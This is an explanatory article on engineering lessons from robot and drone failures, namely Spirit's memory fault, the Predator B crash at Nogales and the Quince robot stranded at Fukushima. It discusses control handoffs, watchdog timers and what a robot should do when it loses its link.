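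*Spirit remains in 'critical' condition* (Harwood, 2004) reported more than 60 resets by that day, while Trosper later gave the figure as 77. The higher figure fits the software's design. If a restart hits a severe error, the computer waits before resetting again, to give the team time to intervene. The waits repeat in a cycle of 15 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, which averages two resets an hour. The loop had probably begun about 35 hours earlier, which gives about 70 resets, and there had been three on 21 January. JPL's later description of a reset "about once an hour" would give only half as many. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* put the total at more than 130 by the time the team regained control.

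The readings also showed that the electronics were warmer and the battery lower than predicted, so the rover had probably stayed awake all night. The team commanded a shutdown, and the signal ended when it should have. A rover can stop transmitting and still be awake, so fifty minutes later they commanded a beep, this time hoping for silence. The rover beeped, which meant it was still awake. JPL's bulletin that evening mentions two failed shutdown commands, but Trosper recalled three.

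The team then tried to cancel the night's relay sessions to save the battery, but Earth had set at Spirit's location, so the commands did not get through. Odyssey unexpectedly received 73 megabits from Spirit, most of it filler. The team had both orbiters turn off the beacons that would have prompted Spirit to transmit overnight.

By now the team had two good clues to the cause. The computer loads a different copy of its software on alternate restarts, so one damaged copy could not explain the repeated restarts. The rover was also sending live readings but never stored data. Both clues suggested a fault in the flash memory, where the rover kept its data files, or in the software that managed it. Earlier that day, the project manager, Pete Theisinger, had warned reporters not to expect "a big sea change in either knowledge or theory" for several days, but it came after one.

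### How deleted files used up the memory

Spirit had 256 megabytes of flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and 128 megabytes of working memory, which loses them. Each time the computer started, it read the directories in the flash memory and built a map of them in working memory.

The basic fault was that this map reserved room for deleted files. Deleting a file freed its space in the flash memory but left a marked entry in the directory, and the map had to include that entry. A directory that had once held 500 files and now held 20 still needed room for 500. The map's size therefore depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held, added up over all the directories.

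Spirit had accumulated files during its seven-month flight and 18 sols on the ground. Some were left over from a version of the software that JPL had replaced after launch. According to *The trouble with Rover is revealed* (Wilson, 2004), engineers sent a program on sol 15 to delete these leftover files, but only half of it arrived. They scheduled the other half for sol 19, which was too late to prevent the fault on sol 18.

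Reeves and Neilson trace the failure through these steps:

1. The map started with 256 kilobytes of working memory. One wrong setting let it take more from the computer's free memory, in blocks of the same size and without limit.
2. On 21 January a test of a motor in one of the science instruments created a large number of new files. The map needed another block, and no free memory remained.
3. The system should have refused to create the file. Because of a second wrong setting, it suspended the task that had asked.
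4. A monitoring program treated the suspended task as a severe error and reset the computer.
5. The computer restarted, rebuilt the same oversized map and ran out of memory again as soon as it tried to create a file.

The map normally had only a little over 4 megabytes of free memory available. This was a much tighter limit than news reports implied when they compared the 128 megabytes of working memory with the 256 megabytes of flash.

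The fault also explains why beeps sometimes worked when data sessions did not. The rover created a small summary file for every data session, which could trigger a reset, but it created no file for a beep. Some engineers suspected the motor hardware because the first reset coincided with the motor test. The test did set off that reset, but the cause was the files it created, not the motor.

Spirit had been sending readings of its free memory all along, but in a format that the normal analysis tools could not use. Only a few people on the software team knew the readings existed. Data from one operational test showed the same loss of memory, but nobody had analysed them.

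### Why the rover stayed awake

Before shutting down, the computer had to stop activity in the flash file system. Only one task at a time could alter the map, and it held a software lock while doing so. The suspended task never released its lock, and the shutdown task waited for that lock without a time limit, so the computer stayed on. The same lock kept the computer from reading stored files and preparing new data frames, so the radio kept sending the same frame.

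The electronics normally went off at about 15:30 and came back on the next morning, when the solar panels produced enough current. This time they ran through the night. When the battery fell too low, the rover's fallback shutdown ran into the same lock. Two software shutdowns had now failed, but a separate circuit that protects the batteries could still disconnect them because it did not need the computer. It did so sometime between 4:28 and 6:15 on 24 January. The electronics went off, and sunlight restarted them at 8:57.

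### 24 January: starting without the flash memory

Trosper said the lead software architect suspected that the trouble came from reading the flash memory at start-up. The team had a command to start the computer without this step, in what they called "crippled mode". Hardware on the rover handles the command without the software and sets a switch that the computer checks when it starts. If the switch is on, the computer creates an empty file system in working memory and gives it the name of the one in flash. All the other programs run as usual, but they have a tenth of the storage, and anything they save is lost when the power goes off.

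The team sent the command repeatedly from 8:30 to 11:08. They received nothing at 9:35, when the rover should have made contact. At 11:00 the rover began the session that its low-power response adds, which confirmed that the batteries had run down. Crippled mode takes effect only at a restart, so the team also sent a reset command. *Spirit upgraded to 'serious' condition* (Harwood, 2004) quotes Theisinger as saying that they timed the commands to arrive just after this session had begun, so that they would see it start at 10 bits per second and then see the effect of the reset.

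After restarting, the rover transmitted at 120 bits per second for nearly an hour without another reset, according to JPL's *Spirit Condition Upgraded as Twin Rover Nears Mars* (2004). If the flash memory or its software had caused the fault, the rover should now also be able to sleep. The team commanded a 24-hour shutdown shortly before the session was due to end, so that an early loss of signal would show that the command had worked. The signal stopped early, and the rover did not answer the two beep commands they then sent. This silence was convincing because, in the failed test the day before, the rover had still been awake and had answered.

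Theisinger changed Spirit's condition from "critical" to "serious" about 12 hours before Opportunity landed.

### From control to repair

Crippled mode could not show whether the flash chips or the file software had failed, because it avoided both. According to Spaceflight Now's *Bogged down software could explain Spirit's ailment*, tests on 25 January showed that the chips were healthy, but separate groups kept working on two other theories. The team had to resend the crippled-mode command every morning because the switch reset when the power went off.

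The team began retrieving the stored science data on 27 January, Reeves told Rayl (*Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, 2004). A day later they recalibrated the high-gain antenna and regained a faster link. On 30 January, mission manager Mark Adler said at a briefing that they could now see the map taking more working memory than was available (Spaceflight Now, *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble*). The same sol, they deleted the leftover files and their directories and started the computer in normal mode. The resets had stopped. Wilson's source at JPL said about a thousand files were deleted, while JPL's *Mars Rover Spirit Restored to Health* (2004) reports thousands, and Reeves and Neilson give no number.

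The repeated resets had damaged some of the stored files, so the team decided to erase the flash memory and rebuild the file system. They planned this for 2 February but did it on 4 February, after fully charging the batteries. They started the rover in crippled mode and put a spare copy of its software in working memory. Then they erased the flash in small pieces, checking both stored copies of the software after each one. The procedure would have stopped at the first error, because the team still slightly feared that the flash hardware was at fault. Spirit returned to science the next day.

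New software in April removed the entries for deleted files at each start and limited how long the shutdown task could wait. It also used the rover's alarm clock as a second watchdog timer, to cut the power if a shutdown failed. It did not cap the size of the map. Reeves and Neilson call a cap the correct design, but testing it would have taken too long on a rover with a limited life. Instead, the team agreed to stop all activity if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes.

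### Choosing commands before knowing the cause

The order of the steps in Spirit's recovery is worth copying, though Reeves and Neilson do not present the recovery as a general method. On the afternoon of 23 January, the team did not yet know the cause and had only just begun to receive useful data, but they cut a session short to try to put the rover to sleep because a flat battery could have ended the investigation.

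The team's best commands were also safe whichever explanation was true. A beep used little power, moved nothing and created no file. Crippled mode would have left a healthy rover with less storage until the next shutdown. Erasing the flash memory on 24 January, eleven days before the team did so, might have cured the fault sooner, but it would have destroyed the stored evidence and could have gone badly if the chips were failing. The team waited to erase the memory until they had read out what they could.

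The team did not always choose harmless commands. Every request for data made the rover create a file, which could set off another reset. Nobody could have known this on 22 January, and a team can only check a command against the explanations it has thought of.

Crippled mode worked because it avoided the entire suspect part, and because the rover could receive the command even when its software was not working properly. Reeves and Neilson believe that the mission might have been lost without it. Nobody can test that, but the lock would have obstructed most other repairs, since they needed the file system. The mode still relied on a working receiver, some power and an intact copy of the software. It might have helped the team to recognise a fault in the motor electronics, but would not have fixed it.

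A later Mars rover, Curiosity, also had a memory fault on its 200th sol. One lesson in *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly* is that a spacecraft must be able to send live readings without a working file system.

### Robots that cannot wait

The team took three days to regain control, and Spirit stood safely on the ground throughout. JPL had said in its 22 January bulletin that damaged software or memory could leave the power supply healthy and allow enough time for a recovery. Many other robots cannot pause safely for that long. A tracked robot in a collapsed building, for example, has no sunlight to recharge its battery.

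The objection is right about diagnosis, since nobody can work through a list of possible faults one beep at a time while an aircraft loses height. But Spirit could not simply wait either. Its batteries ran down within three days of the first fault. Spirit survived, and had time for diagnosis, because its designers had given it a circuit that disconnected the batteries and a way to restart in sunlight.

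A robot with less time needs more of this preparation, since its operator can do less once the trouble starts. It needs a stable state it can reach without commands, a way to restart without the part that failed, and a routine for trying to make contact again. The Solem at the World Trade Center had no fallback behaviour for restoring its link, and the crew had to resort to pulling on a rope. The April software added some of this preparation to Spirit, which would now enter crippled mode on its own after several resets in a row, without waiting for anyone on Earth to work out what was wrong.

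## The Predator B drone lost near Nogales, 2006

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the US border in Arizona glided into a hillside with its engine stopped. The pilot had moved control from a frozen console to a working one, and a lever on the second console had cut off the fuel. Investigators found nothing wrong with the engine itself. The crew lost contact with the aircraft two minutes into its descent, which lasted about 17 minutes.

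US Customs and Border Protection owned the drone, which had a wingspan of 66 feet (20 metres). The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots, who flew it from a ground control station at Libby Army Airfield in Sierra Vista. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the federal government, had never before investigated an unmanned aircraft crash. Its *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the sequence of events and the probable cause. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, covers the design of the consoles in more detail.

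### One lever with two jobs

The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second, whose levers then worked the aircraft instead of the camera. The "condition lever" had these functions:

| Position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
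|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Widens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so for most of a flight the second console was set to stop the engine. This did no harm as long as the first console had control.

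The consoles often froze. A log in the station recorded 16 lockups from 12 December 2005 onwards, which crews usually cleared by switching the power off and on. On the evening before the crash, the first console could not connect to the aircraft. On the manufacturer's advice, a technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles. Both then worked, and the drone took off almost two hours late. The NTSB later objected that swapping cards might only move a fault to the backup console.

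### From the transfer to the crash

The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 03:00. Later, the lower screen of his console went blank and came back with frozen data. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. The pilot also phoned his instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp.

The checklist for changing consoles had five items. The pilot had to check that the stability system was on and the ignition was "hot", then match the condition, speed and power levers to their positions on the first console. The checklist also required pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. The pilot did not consult it. He said that he had checked the stability system and the ignition, but was in a hurry and did not match the levers.

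The station's recorders captured what followed:

| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The condition lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft turns left |
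| 03:35:03 | All data and video stop |

The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The second console's upper display did not show engine data, because camera operators had no use for it. The engine warning was on the lower display, among several others that were not ordered by priority. An alarm sounded, but its tone was the same for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the drone had lost its satellite link. The link did fail, but only because the engine had stopped and the aircraft, now on battery power, was switching off equipment.

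According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too, but the recorded data later showed that it was working. The crew then cut the power to the ground antenna system so that the drone would start its lost-link procedure, in which it flies a set course by itself. This is probably why the data stopped at 03:35:03. The pilot expected the drone to climb to 15,000 feet, but it had no engine power. It was also not set to climb that high, because another pilot had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet before take-off and nobody had raised it.

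The instructor arrived shortly afterwards and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then the drone had sunk too low for a direct radio link. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. He would have had to move the lever forward while the link still worked. The crew had instead used a procedure meant for a healthy aircraft that has lost its link, although the link was working and the engine had stopped.

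The drone had also switched off its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. Controllers expected it to fly the same course at 15,000 feet that it had flown after earlier link losses. Instead, it was gliding through airspace that other aircraft could use, and when controllers asked the pilot where it was, he did not know. It crashed at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone.

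### How to avoid a jump

When control passes from one console to another, the new console's settings immediately take effect as commands, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

Suppose a drone is cruising at 70% throttle and the throttle lever on the second console is at 20%. If the pilot transfers control without touching the lever, the throttle command drops by 50 percentage points in one step. The simplest remedy is to move the second lever to 70% before the transfer. If the pilot sets it to 67%, the command changes by only 3 points.

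Alternatively, the new console can start from the current value. At the transfer, the computer subtracts the new lever's position from the old command, 70 − 20 = 50, and adds the difference to the lever's position. The command stays at 20 + 50 = 70. Engineers call this a "bumpless transfer".

The correction cannot be permanent, because a lever pulled all the way back would still command 50% throttle. The computer might fade it out at 5 points per second, giving the pilot ten seconds to move the lever. Or it might hold the throttle at 70% and ignore the lever until the pilot has moved it to that position. The display then needs to show the target, because a pilot who pushes the lever from 20% to 40% without effect could easily conclude that the console has locked up.

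Fading gradually from one lever's setting to the other's would not have saved the Predator B. Its condition lever had a range from 0 to 100%, with the fuel on below 33% and off above it. If the pilot's lever stood at 10% and the camera operator's at 50%, a command moving at 5 points per second would cross the limit after (33 − 10) ÷ 5 = 4.6 seconds, so the engine would still stop, only slightly later. When a control acts as a switch, the two levers have to match before the transfer, or the aircraft has to keep its current state until the pilot deliberately changes it.

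Automatic controllers can have a hidden mismatch too. Many add up past errors so they can correct a persistent one. Suppose a standby controller adds one point of throttle per second for every knot the aircraft is below its target speed. If the aircraft flies one knot too slowly for a minute, the controller accumulates 60 points, which it would apply when it took over. To prevent this, engineers make the standby controller track the actual throttle setting until it takes control.

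### Mode error

Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares an aircraft's modes to those of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player but turns off the television, because the remote was still in television mode. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and their automation at Ohio State University, treat this kind of mistake as a joint failure of a person who loses track of the mode and a machine that gives the same action different meanings in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, also point out that with automation a person can make such an error by doing nothing.

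The Nogales accident resembles the Darmstadt operators' mistake of driving their robot when they meant to move its arm. Those operators had moved the stick themselves, whereas the Predator pilot never touched the condition lever. Another person had set it correctly for the camera, and the transfer changed what the lever did.

Sarter and Woods collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by their automation, watched others train on highly automated aircraft, and then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. When the pilots had to abort a take-off in one part of the test, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it to get full manual control. Afterwards, 15% of these pilots could describe which modes had been active, so they had the knowledge but had not used it in time. Only four of the 20 managed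 the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had just been following standard procedure.

The test shows that qualified pilots can misread a mode under time pressure even when they know how the system works. In another part of the test, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision, and fourteen of them thought they could use at least one method that was wrong for the situation. The test's percentages do not predict how often drone pilots will make errors, because the test was small and Sarter and Woods designed it to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding.

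An airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990 shows how slowly people may discover such an error. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. This put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines at idle, probably without the pilot realising. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

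### A safer sequence for the handoff

The Nogales checklist included matching the levers and preparing to switch back. The rest of the accident suggests a fuller sequence:

1. State the current mode and settings aloud. A frozen screen may show old values, but the levers on the old console still stand where the pilot left them.
2. Match the new controls to those settings, and have a second person compare the two consoles. The instructor's quick diagnosis suggests how little time this check needs.
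3. Transfer control, and announce the moment of transfer so that everyone knows which console is in command.
4. Confirm the transfer from the aircraft's response. Engine power and temperature should hold steady, and a small change of heading should produce a small turn. A lit screen proves only that the screen works.
5. Keep a way back until the new console has passed this test. Someone stays at the old console, and nobody moves its levers or cuts its power.

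At Nogales, the agent had left and the technician cut power to the first console's processor after the transfer. Switching back might not have worked anyway, because that console had locked up. The crew had another backup, a mobile control station that had been running throughout the flight, but they turned to it only after cutting the link.

The pilot may also have had more time than he thought. The autopilot was holding the drone's altitude, speed and heading before the link went down, so taking the time to match three levers would probably not have put the drone at risk. He could not be sure, because the system did not show what had frozen or how much still worked. A clear message that the autopilot was still flying the aircraft could have given him less reason to hurry.

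### The pilot, the checklist and the console

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's "failure to use checklist procedures" and the absence of the flight instructor. It listed the repeated lockups, poor maintenance and weak oversight by the border agency as contributing factors. The statement of probable cause does not mention the lever's double function.

The pilot's preparation mattered. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no equivalent of the Predator B's condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training record showed that he had not completed the modules on ground or in-air handovers. The border agency had approved him verbally, provided an instructor was in the station. He had a usable checklist at the console, and following it would have kept the engine running.

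In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues argue that the operators' errors probably resulted from faulty design and poor management. They say the crash could have been prevented by a warning and a lockout that blocked any transfer with mismatched controls. They also criticise the NTSB for concentrating on the people closest to the accident. That criticism is fair to the probable-cause statement but less fair to the letter, which identifies the dual-function lever as a hazard. The letter's first recommendation is to change the system so that nobody can shut down the engine by accident, while emergency training is the fifteenth.

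An earlier incident is further evidence against the console's design. In July 2004, the engine of an Altair, a very similar General Atomics drone, shut down after its crew changed operating positions and cut off the fuel, but they restarted it in time. Together, the two incidents make it harder to blame one badly prepared pilot, though they are not enough to establish an error rate.

The number of lockups is another reason not to rely on a checklist, since even very careful crews will eventually miss a step if they repeat it often enough. Sixteen lockups in 134 days is about 44 a year. If every one led to a transfer and crews matched the levers correctly 99 times out of 100, this one drone would still have an accidental shutdown about every two years and four months. Both assumptions are only illustrative, and some lockups happened on the ground.

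A lockout also needs careful design. If it compared the levers on the two consoles and the first console had frozen, it might read an old lever position and block a transfer that the pilot urgently needed. It could avoid this by comparing the new console's lever with the aircraft's actual fuel valve. Sarter and Woods warn that such blocks work only if there is a single correct action for what the user intends, or if the machine can infer the intention. The fuel lever nearly meets the first condition, since a pilot changing consoles in flight almost always wants the engine to keep running. A separate, deliberate command could cover exceptions such as an engine fire.

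### What changed afterwards

After the crash, someone proposed a lockout of this kind for the Predator B. The NTSB could not assess it in October 2007 because the border agency and General Atomics had not yet released the design details. Consoles had continued to lock up after the crash. In November 2006, one froze while another of the agency's Predator Bs was flying an experimental mission. The pilot ordered the drone home, but a camera fault changed his view during the landing, and he steered it off the runway.

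*Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (NTSB, 2007) lists all 22 of the NTSB's recommendations, 17 to the border agency and five to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation. The five for the regulator deal with transponder power, recorded conversations, joint reviews with air traffic control, emergency procedures and incident reports. None of these five would have required consoles to match before a transfer, so the NTSB left that problem to the border agency and the manufacturer.

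In 2012, Robert Concannon and Scott Worrells surveyed 39 pilots and camera operators of General Atomics drones. They report in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that 34 agreed their aircraft had measures to prevent an accidental engine shutdown, and 32 agreed the aircraft could restart its engine without a link to the ground. Twenty-eight considered the visual warnings adequate, and 24 considered the audible ones adequate.

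These answers show what crews believed, and Concannon worked for General Atomics. Respondents did not have to name the measures in the question about shutdowns, so a crew member could have agreed because of a better checklist. Most respondents disagreed that the design of the controls and the station reflected modern knowledge of human factors.

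## The robot Quince at Fukushima, 2011

In October 2011, a rescue robot called Quince lost its only link to its operators when its communication cable snagged and broke inside a reactor building at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The Predator crew, by contrast, had cut a working link themselves. Quince stopped, as it was programmed to, and nobody could order it to move again.

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out the plant's cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, hydrogen explosions damaged their buildings, and the radiation was too high for people to go in and look. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues describe how they refitted existing rescue robots for the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), in *Emergency response to the nuclear accident* (2013). Koyanagi, a member of the team, gives more of the engineering detail in *災害対応ロボットの実用化と課題*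 (roughly, "Disaster-response robots in practice and their problems", 2012).

### Preparing for radiation

Quince weighed 26 kilograms and ran on wide tracks, with four smaller tracked legs that swivelled to help it climb stairs. Its battery lasted about three hours on a charge. Its builders had designed it to search enclosed spaces after disasters, and the Chiba city fire service had tried it out for six months. Its design did not account for nuclear accidents, so the team had to find out whether radiation would destroy its electronics.

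They ran the electronics next to a cobalt source until each part had received 200 sieverts (Sv), many times the dose that kills a person. One laser range sensor stopped responding at about 124 Sv. A small camera's colours changed at about 169 Sv, and the camera later failed to restart. Most of the other parts kept working.

Koyanagi estimated that a three-hour mission would expose the robot to 0.06–0.09 Sv, so even 100 missions would stay below 10 Sv. The team therefore left out heavy shielding, which would have made the robot much worse at driving and climbing. They had tested only one of each part and had not turned the motors during the test, but the margin was large.

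They also had to prepare the robot for TEPCO operators who had never used it. Nuclear Engineering International describes a screen with seven camera views, including one of the cable reel and one of a radiation meter on the mast. The screen also showed how much cable the robot had unreeled and the robot's tilt, which the Inuktun operators in New York had to guess.

### Why the builders chose a cable

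In mid-April 2011 the team tested all of Quince's radios, and some that the rules normally restrict, in a reactor building that was being prepared for decommissioning at the Hamaoka plant. The radios worked only where their antennas had a clear line of sight to each other. Covering the whole building would have required several hundred antennas. Koyanagi notes that plant staff could use cordless phones indoors only because such buildings already had 100 to 250 antennas for the phones.

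The cable had to transmit at least 30 megabits per second over about 500 metres, and the robot had to be able to carry it. The team tried several types, including optical fibre and ordinary network cable. They chose a twisted pair of wires with VDSL, which sends broadband data over telephone-type lines.

Thick concrete does not weaken the signal in a cable, but the cable can catch on things, and the robot has to wind it in on the way back. Quince carried the reel on board and laid the cable behind it, so it did not have to drag the whole length through the building. When the cable pulls tight around a corner, friction multiplies the force needed to move it by e^(μθ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the total angle of the bends in radians. If μ is 0.3, one right-angled corner multiplies the force by 1.6, and four corners multiply it by 6.6. A reel that works well in a straight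 corridor may therefore overload after a few turns on a staircase.

A robot can also break the cable it lays by speeding up or slowing down, which adds tension, according to Matsushita, Miura and Okugawa's *Influence of Cable Drum Rotational Stiffness* (2022). They worked on a reel that adjusts its rotation to the tension.

### Six missions and a broken cable

Quince left for Fukushima on 20 June. *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2* ("Quince's work at the Fukushima nuclear plant"), a log by the robot's builders at Chiba Institute of Technology, lists six missions that year. On the first, Quince was supposed to install a gauge for the contaminated water in the basement of Unit 2 but got stuck on a staircase landing, Deccan Herald reported. In July it collected dust samples on the second and third floors of Unit 2 and inspected a spray cooling system in Unit 3. In September it measured radiation and took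 photographs on the first floors of both buildings.

The crews worked from a neighbouring building, or from a van or shielded vehicle parked tens of metres away. According to the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers, a commander gave the orders and an operator steered, while others kept records and handled the equipment. The crews paid special attention to where the cable ran, because a robot that lost its link could not come back.

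On 20 October, Quince climbed to the third floor of Unit 2, checked important equipment there and went on to the fuel pool on the fifth floor. Its radiation readings ranged from 9 millisieverts per hour on the first floor to 40 on the third, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On the way back across the third floor, the cable tangled with part of the building, the reel overloaded and the cable broke.

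Press reports gave slightly different accounts. Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* reports that the robot got stuck first and lost communication later, while *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed* describes a sudden shutdown. All three accounts could be true if the tangled cable first held the robot in place and then broke, stopping the motors.

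As with the Solem in 2001, nobody went in to fetch the robot. At 40 millisieverts per hour, a worker who took 15 minutes to reach it and carry it out would have received 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the normal annual limit for a Japanese nuclear worker.

### What the next robots changed

Two new Quinces arrived in February 2012. Each had a fully automatic cable reel, a faster connection and a redesigned screen with warnings. They also carried radios, so that one could rescue the other. Koyanagi describes the procedure:

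1. One robot works while the second waits near the operators.
2. If the first robot's cable fails, the operators drive the second one close to it.
3. The two robots connect by radio over this short distance.
4. The operators control both robots through the second robot's cable and drive them back together.

The scheme uses radio only between antennas in sight of each other, where the Hamaoka tests had shown it to work. One cable has to carry the data for both robots, so the software limits each to its essential functions. The second robot, with its own cable, has to pass the place where the first got caught and arrive before the first robot's battery runs out.

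By July 2012, the log in Chiba Institute of Technology's *過酷災害対応ロボットRosemary* (2012) ("Rosemary, a robot for severe disasters") listed five more missions, including one on 13 June in which a robot surveyed the fifth floor of Unit 2 again. It lists no further broken cables and no use of the rescue procedure. This is weak evidence that the new reel was better, since the first Quince had also returned from its first five missions.

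The next model, Rosemary, carried its reel horizontally. This made room for more than 500 metres of thicker cable, which no longer worked loose when the robot shook. Rosemary ran for five hours on a charge, and workers could plug it in instead of changing a contaminated robot's batteries by hand. These changes brought its weight to 42 kilograms.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

Silence on a data link may mean that the link has failed, or only that the operator has no new order to send. The operator's console therefore sends a heartbeat, a short message repeated at a fixed interval. Each heartbeat restarts a watchdog timer on the robot. If the timer runs out before another heartbeat arrives, the robot begins its fallback behaviour.

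Suppose a robot is driving at 0.5 metres per second with a timeout of one second. If the link fails just after a heartbeat, the robot travels 0.5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 1 metre per second squared adds 0.125 metres (v² ÷ 2a), so the robot stops after about 63 centimetres, which could take it over the edge of a staircase. With a timeout of 0.2 seconds, it would stop after about 23 centimetres.

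But a short timeout causes false alarms. Suppose the console sends ten heartbeats a second and the radio loses one in ten at random. The 0.2-second timer runs out whenever two in a row go missing, which happens about every 11 seconds, so the robot would make little progress. The one-second timer runs out only after ten losses in a row, about once in 35 years. In a real building it would run out far more often, because losses come in clusters, such as when the robot passes behind a pillar. A timeout has to be longer than the dropouts the operator expects and can tolerate.

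Quince's program stopped all its motors within one second of losing the link. At 1.2 metres per second, its speed on flat ground, the robot could travel up to 1.2 metres in that time. Slowing a robot down is often better than shortening its timeout. At 0.2 metres per second, a robot with a one-second timeout can stop after 22 centimetres and still ignore short dropouts.

The program that reads the operator's controls should send the heartbeat. If the console's network hardware sends it instead, the heartbeat can continue after the control program freezes, and the robot keeps following the last command. The robot should also send heartbeats back, so that the console can mark the picture as old when they stop. The timer needs to work even if the robot's main computer crashes, so designers often put it in separate hardware.

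When the link returns, the robot should wait for a new command. Otherwise, it could lurch if the operator has been pushing the stick forward in frustration. At Nogales, the mismatched lever similarly took effect as soon as control passed to the second console.

### Choosing a fallback

A watchdog timer only detects that the link is gone. Someone has to decide beforehand what the robot does next.

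**Stopping and waiting** is right if the robot is stable at rest, is not in anyone's way, and either the link is likely to come back or someone can reach the robot. The link is likely to come back after a short burst of interference, for example, or once a console is restarted. The robot is lost if it stops where no signal or person can reach it. Stopping can also hurt people, such as by blocking a rescue crew's only way out. Quince's stop prevented a runaway, which Koyanagi calls the worst outcome of a lost link, but waiting could not restore the link because the cable was broken.

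**Retracing the path to the last point with a signal** suits a robot that has driven out of radio range along a route that is still open. The robot has to record its route and be able to follow it back without help. It may be lost if its position estimate has drifted or if rubble has fallen behind it, and it may hit a rescuer who has been following it.

A robot can record a route with a stereo camera. While a person drives the robot out, its software builds a chain of small overlapping maps from the camera's pictures. The robot can later follow the route on its own by comparing the camera's view with these maps.

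Retracing a route by camera is harder if the robot turns around instead of reversing, because places look different from the opposite direction. Smoke and darkness would make it harder still.

Retracing its path would not have reconnected Quince, because the robot was standing where the cable had last worked. Quince was already on its way back, so a program that reversed the last few minutes of driving would have taken it deeper into the building, possibly over its own loose cable.

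In a **return home**, the robot goes back to its starting point or to another place chosen in advance. It needs a route it can manage alone, enough energy and a safe place to arrive. A robot that cannot open a closed door or climb down a staircase unaided may get stranded halfway. A returning aircraft can collide with others if it flies at an unexpected altitude, and a contaminated ground robot can expose people who are not prepared for its arrival. Quince would have had to find its way down two floors by itself, but its builders had set it up for an operator to steer.

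A robot that loses contact can continue its task for a fixed time, which makes sense when it can work safely alone and the operator expects the gap in contact. In underground competitions, teams have deliberately sent robots beyond radio range to collect data and bring it back. But the robot gets further from help as the operator becomes less sure where it is, and nobody can stop it in time if it is using a cutting tool or if people may enter the area.

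The time limit depends on the energy needed for the return. Suppose a robot has 60 minutes of battery left, needs 25 minutes to get back and should keep 15 in reserve. It can work where it is for 20 minutes before turning back. If it moves further away during that time, each extra minute out adds a minute to the return, so it has to turn around after 10 minutes.

Robots can combine these responses. A ground robot might stop at once, wait 30 seconds in case the dropout is short, and then retrace its path. EFF, a digital rights group, published a flight plan for the Shadow, a military drone, in which the aircraft first holds at a set point until communications return. If they do not, the operator directs it to a recovery point to land. The second step requires a channel that still works, so an aircraft also needs an onboard instruction for when every channel fails.

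### The Fire Scout that did not return

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than 3,000 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes), lost its link during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland, after about 75 minutes in the air according to FlightGlobal. Its program should have sent it straight back to the airfield to land. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy commander as saying, "That did not happen as planned."

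The helicopter flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) to the north-northwest and entered restricted airspace. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it was about 40 miles from Washington. The operators regained control after about 30 minutes by switching to another ground control station, according to IEEE Spectrum. At Nogales, a change of station had stopped the engine.

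The Navy blamed the Fire Scout's failure on a software fault, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. Quince's simple fallback worked as intended but still left the robot stranded, while the Fire Scout's more ambitious fallback failed when the crew needed it. Crews can test a fallback by deliberately switching off the link where a failure would do little harm. An aircraft could also carry a separate program that makes it land if it leaves a permitted area, so that one software fault does not remove every protection.

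### Robots in the reactors now

Fifteen years after the accident, crews at Fukushima Daiichi still use both cables and radio, and both still cause trouble. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 1 Primary Containment Vessel Internal Investigation* (2024) reports that in early 2024 the company had to look for the causes of cable problems affecting a snake-like robot it was using to investigate Unit 1.

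In March 2026, operators flew 95-gram drones through Unit 3's containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor. TEPCO (2026) explains that larger equipment would have needed a wider opening, which would have taken time to build. *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that operators flew the drones one at a time. The drones' video showed a hole in the bottom of the reactor's pressure vessel, with what is probably melted fuel hanging from it.

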